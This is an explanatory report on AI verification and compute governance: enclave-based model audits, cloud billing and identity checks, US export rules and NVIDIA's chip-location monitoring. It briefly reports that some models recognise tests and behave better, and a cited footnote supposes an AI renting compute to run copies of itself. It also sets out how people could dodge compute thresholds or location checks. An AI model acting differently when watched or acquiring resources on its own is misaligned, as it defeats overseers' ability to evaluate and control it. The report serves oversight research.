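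### Larger models and deeper tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fit on one GPU, but the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current confidential computing is impractical for models of that size. Trask and colleagues say their next step is large groups of connected servers.

Enclaves can already handle models between these extremes. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial on the hosting service of their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the trial with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips.

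Pour Demain also went beyond questions and answers. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internals because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, since a model may recognise a test it has never seen. An evaluator might learn more from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

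Pour Demain read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the British institute that copies them as each layer runs. Reading them inside an enclave was slow. With GLM-5.1, confidential mode added about 33% to the running time when vllm-lens was on, compared with about 7% in ordinary use.

This is because vllm-lens has to turn off command recording, the remedy that nearly eliminated the delay in Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test. Replaying a recording skips the code that copies the activations.

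Most of the slowdown comes from vllm-lens rather than from confidential mode. In one set of timings, a job outside confidential mode took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software and 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens. Running vllm-lens in confidential mode raised the time to 2.168 seconds. Engineers have tuned serving software for customers who want quick answers, and an evaluator who wants to look inside the model loses the benefit of that tuning. A fivefold slowdown would ruin a commercial service, but an evaluator running a limited number of tests can usually accept it. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better design could restore some of the speed by recording every layer except those under inspection.

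Giving an evaluator access to a model's internals makes the developer's secrets harder to protect, because activations reveal more about the model than its answers do. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what the evaluator can take out of the enclave. Broader access also requires more negotiation between the evaluator and the developer, which was already the slow part of the process.

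### What no customer had ordered

Google could rent the evaluators a confidential machine because businesses were already paying for such machines. PySyft, the software that let two parties approve each other's code, has a different history. OpenMined began developing it in 2017, and more than 400 people have contributed. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for several years of support. It lists Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Christchurch Call, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta among the project's early backers.

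Some of those backers are technology companies, but they appear as supporters of a non-profit, not as buyers of a product. Much of OpenMined's work went into mundane problems that arise only when organisations share a machine. For example, they may update their software at different times or refuse to allow new connections through their firewalls. A company that rents an enclave to guard its own data does not face most of these problems.

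Related demand exists in medicine, where a hospital may want to try a company's model on patient records it cannot release. Trask and colleagues point to MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on data that stays with the institution holding it. Researchers have also evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in Google's confidential cloud. If hospitals come to pay for such services, AI evaluators could use the same software as well as the same chips. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to use PySyft in its research on AI evaluation, but that is publicly funded work, not commercial demand.

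Somebody also has to pay the evaluator. AVERI took no compensation for testing Gemini, and its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. This arrangement can support a pilot but hardly a routine service. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested an industry-wide fund, or a rule under which companies pay for an audit but cannot choose the auditor. He cited financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on the companies they audit.

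Commercial demand seems more likely to produce proof that the tested model is the one on sale. The Gemini tests gave the public no such proof, which would have required a matching attestation from Google's public service. That service offered no attestation when Ansari checked in May.

Developers have their own reason to want this proof, because an intruder or a disloyal employee might tamper with a model in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to particular weights. The workshop also covered methods that rely less on special hardware. An auditor can rerun a sample of requests and compare the answers, although the same model may give slightly different answers when its chips add numbers in a different order. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a certain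 model produced an answer. Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answer, but researchers have narrowed the gap over the last two years.

None of this obliges a company to let anyone test its model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, does not specify what this means in practice. From January 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will go further in one respect by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. But these are audits of compliance, and an auditor could conceivably check that a company followed its procedures without testing the model.

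Evaluators still depend heavily on a company's consent to test its models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, while giving access to similar American organisations. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist.

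When ITPro published its article, Anthropic's reasons were not public and the company had not answered a request for comment. The American government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June, but ITPro does not report that this influenced the decision. The Cabinet Office, replying for the British government, said the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. The office did not suggest Anthropic had broken any obligation.

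An enclave might have helped if Anthropic was worried that the institute could leak or copy the model. But it would have made no difference if the company or the American government did not want a foreign agency to learn what the model could do, because the agency would learn about the model's abilities from the test results even if the weights and questions stayed secret.

### Checking a treaty

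States that agreed to limit dangerous AI would face the same conflict between secrecy and inspection, with more at stake. An inspector from one country could bring secret questions about weapons, a company in another could bring its model, and the enclave could release only a pass or a fail. *AViD Workshop 2026* also raises the idea of letting an AI system analyse confidential records and share only the combined results. The article predicts strong demand for such tools if governments or developers agree to slow AI development, since each would want evidence that the others were complying.

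Baker and colleagues have warned that today's chips have severe weaknesses that a state could exploit. The researchers at the AViD meeting discussed what else a treaty would need, including enclosures around the machines that prevent physical tampering or at least record it. Because attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer, some participants also wanted open hardware designs that other countries could inspect.

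Even then, *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that relying mainly on reports from chips inside a rival's data centre would probably not be enough. It recommends adding measurements from outside the chips, such as sensors that record how much power they draw. These measurements are rough, which is partly an advantage, because they can help distinguish kinds of work without revealing a model's details. They could also make forbidden work harder to disguise.

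A treaty might also limit training, but methods for proving how much computation a company used to train a model are less advanced than those for checking a finished one. Replacing the chips in existing data centres would be expensive and could raise new security worries. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to avoid replacing them, in which an inspector would challenge a machine to prove what its memory contains or that the memory has been erased. If the inspector can account for all the memory, there is no room left for a hidden program.

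## Cloud billing records and identity checks

Cloud companies have to bill customers who train models on rented chips, so they keep records of how much computation each customer used. To write a bill, a cloud company must know who is paying, which chips they had and for how long. These records prove much less than a cryptographic record of the training would, but they already exist.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what a regulator could learn from cloud companies' records. They read the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed six providers about what they collect.

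| What a cloud company records | Main commercial use | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, card details, internet addresses | Payment, marketing, fraud checks | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Keeping the service healthy | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are (some companies only) | Tuning the service | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
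| The customer's code and data | None: companies normally neither inspect nor keep it | Not applicable |

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, are the most promising of these records. The cloud company assigns the chips, so a customer has almost no way to change the count. Both sides also have a financial reason to check it, since customers dispute overcharges and the cloud company loses income on any hours it fails to bill.

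Companies also tend to keep invoices, because they need them for their accounts. A cloud company has less reason to keep minute-by-minute measurements of each chip once it has fixed whatever fault it was looking for.

### Cloud companies as go-betweens

Governments already make airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board certain people. Heim and colleagues would give cloud companies comparable duties towards AI developers. They describe four roles:

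- As securers, cloud companies would protect models and data from theft. Their present defences are good enough against opportunists but not against hackers working for a state.
- As record keepers, they would retain information about who used how much compute. This mostly means keeping what they already collect.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and claims, such as a claim to have trained several small models and not one large one. They can probably estimate the amount of computation and recognise very large training jobs. They cannot tell which data went into a model without looking at the customer's files.
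- As enforcers, they would cut off customers who broke the rules. They can already close any account, but cannot pick out and stop one particular model without seeing the customer's code.

The record-keeping role grew out of an earlier proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which recommended that the American government borrow a practice from banking. Banks must verify a customer's identity before moving their money. Cloud companies would do the same for anyone whose compute use passed a threshold, and would report customers who matched the government's high-risk profile.

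Egan and Heim chose total computation as the threshold partly because cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into total computation. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can end a rental at any time, while a government cannot take back an exported chip. For that reason they opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers towards suppliers that the American government could not monitor.

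One of their footnotes raises the possibility that an AI system might try to rent computers for itself, perhaps to run more copies. Such a system could conceivably pay the bill, but it would have more trouble passing a check that a real, legally registered customer held the account.

### Ten thousand chips for a hundred days

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 100 days. The bill shows

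10,000 × 100 × 24 = 24 million chip-hours, or 8.64 × 10^10 chip-seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at full speed. Training never keeps every chip fully busy, so assume it achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The total is then

8.64 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.46 × 10^25 operations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The customer in this example uses more than three times that much computation.

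The bill shows only the chip-hours. The 40% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At full speed the chips would have performed 8.64 × 10^25 operations, while at 11% they would have stayed just under the European threshold. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies rented time by assumed speed, from an empirical one, which uses measurements of how busy the chips were. Published estimates can also differ noticeably. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the rounder speed used here, the same calculation gives about 1.6 × 10^26.

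The bill also doesn't show how the customer divided the time. The 24 million chip-hours could have gone into one large model, fifty small ones or a service answering the public's questions. But the total sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run, so a customer whose total billed computing comes to a tenth of the threshold cannot have crossed it on that cloud.

The customer could instead spread the work evenly over four cloud companies. It could rent 2,500 chips from each for the full 100 days, or rent all 10,000 from one company for 25 days, save the partly trained model and move on to the next. In both cases each company supplies 6 million chip-hours, or about 8.64 × 10^24 operations. All four send correct bills and can honestly report that no customer passed 10^25 operations.

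If a customer splits its computing across four accounts, an overseer would have to discover that the accounts belong to one customer and then add up the four bills. Cloud companies don't need to do this to get paid. Banks call this trick structuring when a customer splits a large transaction to keep each part below the reporting limit.

Two measures could partly solve this problem. Clouds could watch the rate of computation as well as the total, which would expose the customer who rents 10,000 chips from each company in turn. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim would have clouds set warnings at fractions of the threshold. In this example, a warning at half the threshold would go off at all four companies. It would also go off for many customers who never intended to exceed the threshold, so someone would have to sort through the warnings.

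Heim and colleagues hope that the growth of AI will make splitting impractical. If a threshold sits just above today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a customer would have to find more than ten large clouds to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies can supply compute on that scale. The argument is strong for a newly set threshold and the very largest models, but weaker for a model only three times over the threshold, which would need just four clouds.

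Cloud providers could also pool their records, but these describe rival companies' plans, and competition law restricts what competitors may tell each other. Egan and Heim asked the American government to publish guidance on such sharing. Heim and colleagues suggest technical methods that would let providers compare customers without revealing the rest of their records.

### Companies that own their chips

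Some of the largest developers, which are among the developers an overseer would care about most, do not need to rent computing power. Google trains models in its own data centres, so no outside supplier bills it for using the chips. It may keep internal accounts just as detailed as a cloud bill, but no outside party has a reason to dispute an inaccurate count.

Close partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers also weaken this oversight. Heim and colleagues cite the 2024 ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. A cloud company that owns part of its customer, or depends on it for growth, may gain more from the customer's success than from reporting the customer. They suggest extra outside scrutiny of these partnerships, including whistleblower protection and direct inspections, and eventually rules to keep the companies independent of each other. A register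 of chip sales could help inspectors check whether a company had undisclosed machines.

None of these additions comes with the billing system. A government would have to pay for the inspectors and pass the laws.

### What the chips were doing

A cloud company that can count the chips in use might learn more about their purpose from how they behave. Large training jobs tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet, whereas a service that answers the public's questions exchanges data with its users all day.

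Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns, and people who write about oversight often cite its 95% accuracy. The figure comes from work on more than 3,000 jobs recorded at an MIT computing centre. Ansari describes the result as identifying AI training, but Heim and colleagues describe the task as telling apart AI workloads built on ten kinds of model. Success at distinguishing an image model from a language model does not show that the software can catch someone concealing a large training run.

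Heim and colleagues list further reasons for caution. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every alarm went to a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were undeclared training runs, a program that was wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

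When Ansari reviewed the evidence in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested the method against customers trying to fool it. To disguise a training run, a customer could use unusual number formats, leave chips partly idle or add pointless traffic. These tactics waste computing time, which could be expensive enough to deter some companies when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. A government with a strategic reason to hide its work might accept the expense.

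Confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters, which removes some of the evidence, but the cloud company can still use billing records, power readings and the traffic between machines.

Heim and colleagues would use the software as part of a longer procedure. The cloud company would identify the few customers with enough hardware to train a very large model, check who they are and ask them to declare what they are doing. The software would then compare each declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. Staff would talk to the customer before anyone told a regulator, so a modest rate of false alarms would be much easier to tolerate.

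### The American rules

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network. So after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country.

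President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first serious attempt to involve cloud companies in AI oversight. It required owners of very large computing clusters to report their existence and location. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, so the 10,000-chip cluster in the example would not have had to be reported. The order also required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

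To carry this out, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The draft was also based on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers who used American cloud services. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small, through Customer Identification Programs similar to the checks in other industries.

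That breadth drew much of the opposition. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a think tank that promotes technological innovation, agreed with the aim but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Companies and trade groups complained of the cost and warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign clouds, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised the bureau to go ahead with only the identity checks for now, since deciding which models had dangerous cyber abilities would need more work.

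The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The draft rule also had legal support from the 2021 order, but the bureau had not finalized the rule by March 2025, when the policy database AGORA collected the copy used for its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, House members from opposite parties, introduced a lighter approach, the Cloud Security Act. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This may help a company that has found something troubling and worries about breaking its customer's confidence, but it would not make a company look for misuse if it prefers not to.

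The bureau then issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will rent significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese. Data centres and chip exporters must therefore investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

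The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that a data centre that begins renting to such companies after buying its chips also needs a licence, and that one already doing so has 90 days to get it. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performing 1,000 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

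For the customers it covers, the new rule deals fairly well with splitting. Dividing the example's 10,000 chips four ways leaves 2,500 in each part, more than three times the limit. The customer would have to spread the work across at least 14 data centres to keep each one below the limit. Even then, the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as a single whole. Switching clouds every 25 days would not help either, because the limit applies to how many chips a customer can use, not how long it uses them.

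The rule also weakens the objection that customers will leave for foreign clouds, because it applies to chips based on American technology wherever they go. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil that wants these chips has to comply, whoever owns it. This works as long as customers prefer these chips to the alternatives.

The rule is a narrow tool for overseeing AI, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments. Whether it applies depends on who the customer is and how much hardware they can access, and for most purposes not on what they use the hardware for. An American or French company can rent 10,000 chips without triggering the licence requirement for Chinese customers, whatever it trains on them.

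The licence requirement has one exception, for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts to people online. A Chinese shopping company may use a large number of chips for such a system without its data centre needing a licence. But a bill for chip-hours looks the same whether the customer was recommending shoes or training a language model. To rely on the exception safely, a data centre would have to trust the customer's account of the work or identify the work itself, and methods for identifying it are still experimental.

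As of late 2026, some data centres outside the United States are legally required to know who their largest customers are, for trade and national security reasons. The European threshold is in force, but regulators still depend on developers to report their own compute totals. Ansari notes that the threshold is fixed, while the compute used for leading models has been doubling about every six months. One group of researchers has proposed raising the threshold to 10^26.

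A developer can sometimes get similar abilities with less training, for instance by letting a smaller model make many attempts at each question. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that this could in some cases cut the training needed from 10^26 operations to 10^24. None of the thresholds counts the extra computation when the model is used. If the developer rented the chips, a cloud bill would include it, so the billing record would cover more computation than the law that might draw on it.

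### Privacy and foreign customers

A record of chip-hours reveals little about what a customer is working on, and the cloud company already has it. Egan and Heim conclude that their scheme can be effective without sacrificing privacy. Their case is strong as long as the record stays with the cloud company. The customer may see a loss of privacy once a government can read it, because the size and timing of a training run are valuable information to competitors and rival states.

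Foreign customers have particular reasons to worry. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States for failing to protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

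Heim and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Cloud providers could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and withhold detailed records unless an investigator needed them. An American provider could report a German customer to the German government, which would share some information with the US government. Governments could also agree on common standards, as they have for money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force.

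The main answer to complaints about cost and exclusion is that very few customers would face the checks. Even at two dollars per chip-hour, the 24 million chip-hours in the example would cost $48 million. A company that can pay that much can also prove who owns it, and the cloud provider can afford to investigate properly. Banks do this for risky clients, sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on the people behind a company. A student renting one chip would not be checked. The 2024 draft lost this advantage by requiring checks on all foreign customers.

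Thorough investigation matters because ordinary identity details are easy to invent. Heim and colleagues cite websites that claim to use AI to produce convincing photographs of fake identity papers, and the same methods could produce fake company documents. A shell company can also satisfy a billing department as long as its card payments go through on time.

### Identity checks on users of a model

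Companies that sell access to finished models have their own commercial reasons to know their customers. They want to be paid and to avoid losing money to stolen cards, and a competitor may send a model huge numbers of questions to train a copy on the answers. Blocking an abusive customer also achieves little if that customer can quickly open another account.

The same checks can help a provider decide who should have access to its most capable models. Someone repairing a software flaw and someone planning to exploit it may ask about it in identical words, and a biologist's question about a virus can be just as ambiguous. Knowing that the person works for a hospital or a software company's security team gives the provider evidence of their purpose beyond the question itself. A restriction such as Anthropic's on Claude Mythos 5.1 works only if the company can tell who its approved partners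 are.

These checks are harder to run well for a model than for a large cluster of chips. Ansari points out that a training cluster has a few large customers, who commit to jobs that last for weeks. A model provider receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them written by other programs, and can't commission an intelligence report on every customer who spends ten dollars.

A sensible compromise is to ask for little identification from people who want an ordinary model and much more from those who want dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws or designing experiments with viruses. Far fewer people need these abilities than need help with a letter. Checks on large cloud customers are practical because there are few of them, and that advantage partly applies here, although this group is still larger and more varied than the buyers of 10,000 chips.

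Here too, a person can split a suspicious series of questions across several accounts so that no single account looks alarming. This takes only a few borrowed identities, whereas a cloud customer would need several data centres. Ansari treats such splitting as one of the main ways a user can defeat a provider's controls. A provider that ties each account to a verified person makes splitting harder, but it sees only its own accounts, so the person can take some of the questions to a competitor.

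Many users also reach a model through another firm's product, such as a tutoring app or a coding tool. The provider may have checked that firm but know nothing about the product's users. It could require the firm to check them, much as the 2024 draft would have extended identity checks to cloud resellers, but it would then depend on how carefully the firm did so. If a person downloads an open model and runs it at home, there is no provider to check them.

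The privacy objection is stronger than it is for chip rental, because a verified name attached to a history of prompts can reveal an illness, a legal problem or an unpublished invention, while an invoice for chip-hours reveals nothing about a customer's thoughts. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring a training run, and that the law has not caught up with what is technically possible. A provider could reduce the risk by confirming once that a person qualifies and then storing the identity documents separately from the prompts. An investigator would later have to link the two, so the separation protects users only if firm rules govern when that may happen.

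Exclusion is also more likely. A large laboratory can produce company papers and a letter from its lawyers, but an independent security researcher may have neither. Others may live in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept, or have good reasons not to give their name to an American company. Universities and professional bodies could vouch for some of these people. Heim and colleagues want any AI licensing system to include an appeals process, and people refused access to a powerful model could benefit from one too. Without one, a company decides who may do certain kinds of research and doesn't have to explain a refusal.

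Identity checks help an outside overseer only if it can see how the provider applies them. An auditor could compare the list of approved customers with the provider's stated rules, or apply for an account under a false identity to see whether the checks detect it. Providers have little commercial reason to invite either test, and a provider could make an exception for a valuable customer by approving the account itself.

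## Fleet monitoring and location checks for AI chips

Data-centre owners can't monitor 10,000 AI chips in person, so they run software that reports every chip's temperature, power use, errors and settings to a central screen. One overheating rack or wrongly configured driver can slow a job that runs across thousands of chips, and a customer whose contract promises a level of service may ask for money back.

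The same software might also help show where chips end up, which identity checks do not. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Ansari points out that its export rules assume someone can check what happens to a chip after the sale, without providing a way to do it. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into mainland China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, reflects how little is known about chips after they are sold.

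American officials have tried a cruder method, hiding tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. A tracker in a crate can't show where the chips are after they have been unpacked.

### What NVIDIA's software collects

NVIDIA announced its own monitoring service in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. The owner of the chips installs a small program on each server. The program sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud, and the owner sees the results on a dashboard there. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* gives a reason for each item collected, and the reasons are mostly about keeping machines running:

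| Item | Why the owner wants it | What an overseer might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of each chip | Warranty claims, inventory | Compare it with a list of exported chips |
| Server's public internet address | Auditing, tracing outside access | Guess the country, though the address is easy to disguise |
| Power draw and total energy | Power budgets, billing | Estimate how hard the chip has worked |
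| Share of time the tensor units (circuits for AI arithmetic) are busy | Tuning performance | Tell AI work from other computing |
| Firmware and driver versions | Consistent settings, security fixes | Notice a chip with unexpected software |
| Memory errors, temperature | Replacing parts before they fail | Very little |

The tensor readings could help an overseer tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari notes that a power meter alone cannot make this distinction, and knows of no published study of how often such a method would raise false alarms. But confidential mode turns performance counters off, so an overseer could not rely on getting these readings from customers who use it.

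NVIDIA charges nothing for the service, but it collects anonymous fault data from all enrolled machines and plans to use it to predict failures. Chip makers may also want monitoring to protect their more expensive products, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Some customers have bought cheaper gaming chips in bulk and used them to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms, and monitoring could help a company detect this.

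In its December announcement, NVIDIA called the service optional, promised to publish the code of the program that customers install, and said this program could read a chip's state but not change it. It also denied that its chips contain tracking hardware, back doors or kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that NVIDIA therefore could not switch off a smuggled chip even if it found one, although it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

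### Whether it checks location

The idea that this software might catch smugglers comes from a Reuters report, which The Star carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An NVIDIA official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from how long the chip took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can.

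NVIDIA's public documentation is less clear about location checks. Its list of collected data does not include response times, and the release notes in *Fleet Intelligence*, which run to version 1.6, do not mention a location check. The feature may still exist, because NVIDIA's servers could measure response times themselves.

The documentation describes a "compute zone", a label that groups machines by data centre, state or country. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the owner can set this label when enrolling a machine and overwrite it later. The label is good enough for an owner trying to find a broken server, but a smuggler could set it to "Malaysia" when the machine is somewhere else.

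On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. NVIDIA now describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The announcement came in the week that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about China's access to the company's chips.

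Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre chips at that point. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a leading AI developer typically trains on more than 100,000 H100s, so the whole service covered roughly as many chips as one such developer might use. Voltgrid News reported in 2026 that NVIDIA had not given a date for the new requirement (*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

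### Timing a reply

A location check can use response time to limit how far a chip could be from a known place. A server at that place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

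Suppose a company has a licence to use its chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away.

| Fastest reply to Singapore | The chip is within | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | All of China |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | All of China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Shanghai and Beijing, but not Shenzhen |
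| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | Hardly anywhere in China |

A chip in Kuala Lumpur could in theory reply in 3 milliseconds, but it will take longer because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. The server can send many requests and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to establish the chip's maximum distance.

A chip in Shenzhen can't reply in less than 26 milliseconds over fibre. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Because congestion also adds delay, a slow reply is ambiguous. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested connection. The method can therefore clear an honest owner, but a slow reply alone doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled.

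Using several servers narrows the area, though not to an address, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles at once. Voltgrid News, citing CSET, gives the accuracy as about 20 miles at best. An error of 20 miles corresponds to a delay of about a third of a millisecond, which leaves little room for anything that slows the signal.

Location is hardest to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a server in the same city would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could get around a limit based on the speed of signals in fibre. Even at the higher speed, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out China.

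Satellite navigation, as used in phones, is far more precise than estimating location from how long messages take to travel, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers it easier to fake. A false satellite signal can make a receiver appear to be anywhere, whereas nobody can make a message travel faster than light.

### Making sure the right chip answers

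The timing calculation works only if the chip itself sends the reply. Suppose a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore and moves the chips to Shenzhen. If the server times a simple message and requests proof of the chip's identity separately, the computer can answer the first request immediately and forward the second to Shenzhen. The server would wrongly place the chip in Singapore, even though both the response time and the proof of identity were genuine.

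To prevent this, the server has to combine the two requests. It sends an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the whole exchange. The computer in Singapore can still forward the number to Shenzhen, but the round trip now adds to the time the server measures.

Every millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to the limit. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but then a smuggler who found a way to sign faster would make the chip look closer than it was.

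If the smuggler can extract the key, the check fails completely, because the computer in Singapore can then sign without the chip. A smuggler has the chip and can work on it for as long as they like. Researchers with this kind of access forged server attestations in 2025.

Older chips are a more immediate problem. Fleet Intelligence can monitor A100s and H100s, but its daily attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the eight smuggling networks that journalists documented in mid-2024 all dealt in H100s.

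Even a reliable signature only identifies the chip. An official also needs to know where that chip is supposed to be, so IAPS recommends combining the timing check with a central register of chips. A chip found in China may be there legally, since President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200 there. The register would therefore also have to record which chips had permission.

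### What a smuggler could do

An owner who wants to keep machines healthy has no reason to get around the monitoring software, but a smuggler can do so easily, most simply by not installing it. A single command removes a machine that is already enrolled, and NVIDIA recommends using it to retire old machines or fix login problems. The software can also save its data to files on a computer with no internet connection. These options help honest customers, but they mean that a chip that isn't reporting may be broken, retired, offline or smuggled into China.

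NVIDIA's new requirement makes enrolment mandatory for foreign neoclouds, but it does not cover a shell company that buys servers and claims to do engineering work. Someone also has to compare the enrolled serial numbers with sales records to catch a neocloud that enrols only 4,000 of its 5,000 chips. Those records may be scattered, since many chips reach their users inside servers made by companies such as Dell and Super Micro.

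The owner also controls most of what an official would see. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains how to download the inventory as a spreadsheet, which anyone could edit. Version 1.5 added the option to request a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA, so that an official could detect later changes. But owners can choose which groups of machines to include in an inventory report, so an official would still need to ask whether a signed list leaves any out. Owners can also change how long the service keeps data, which is 365 days by default.

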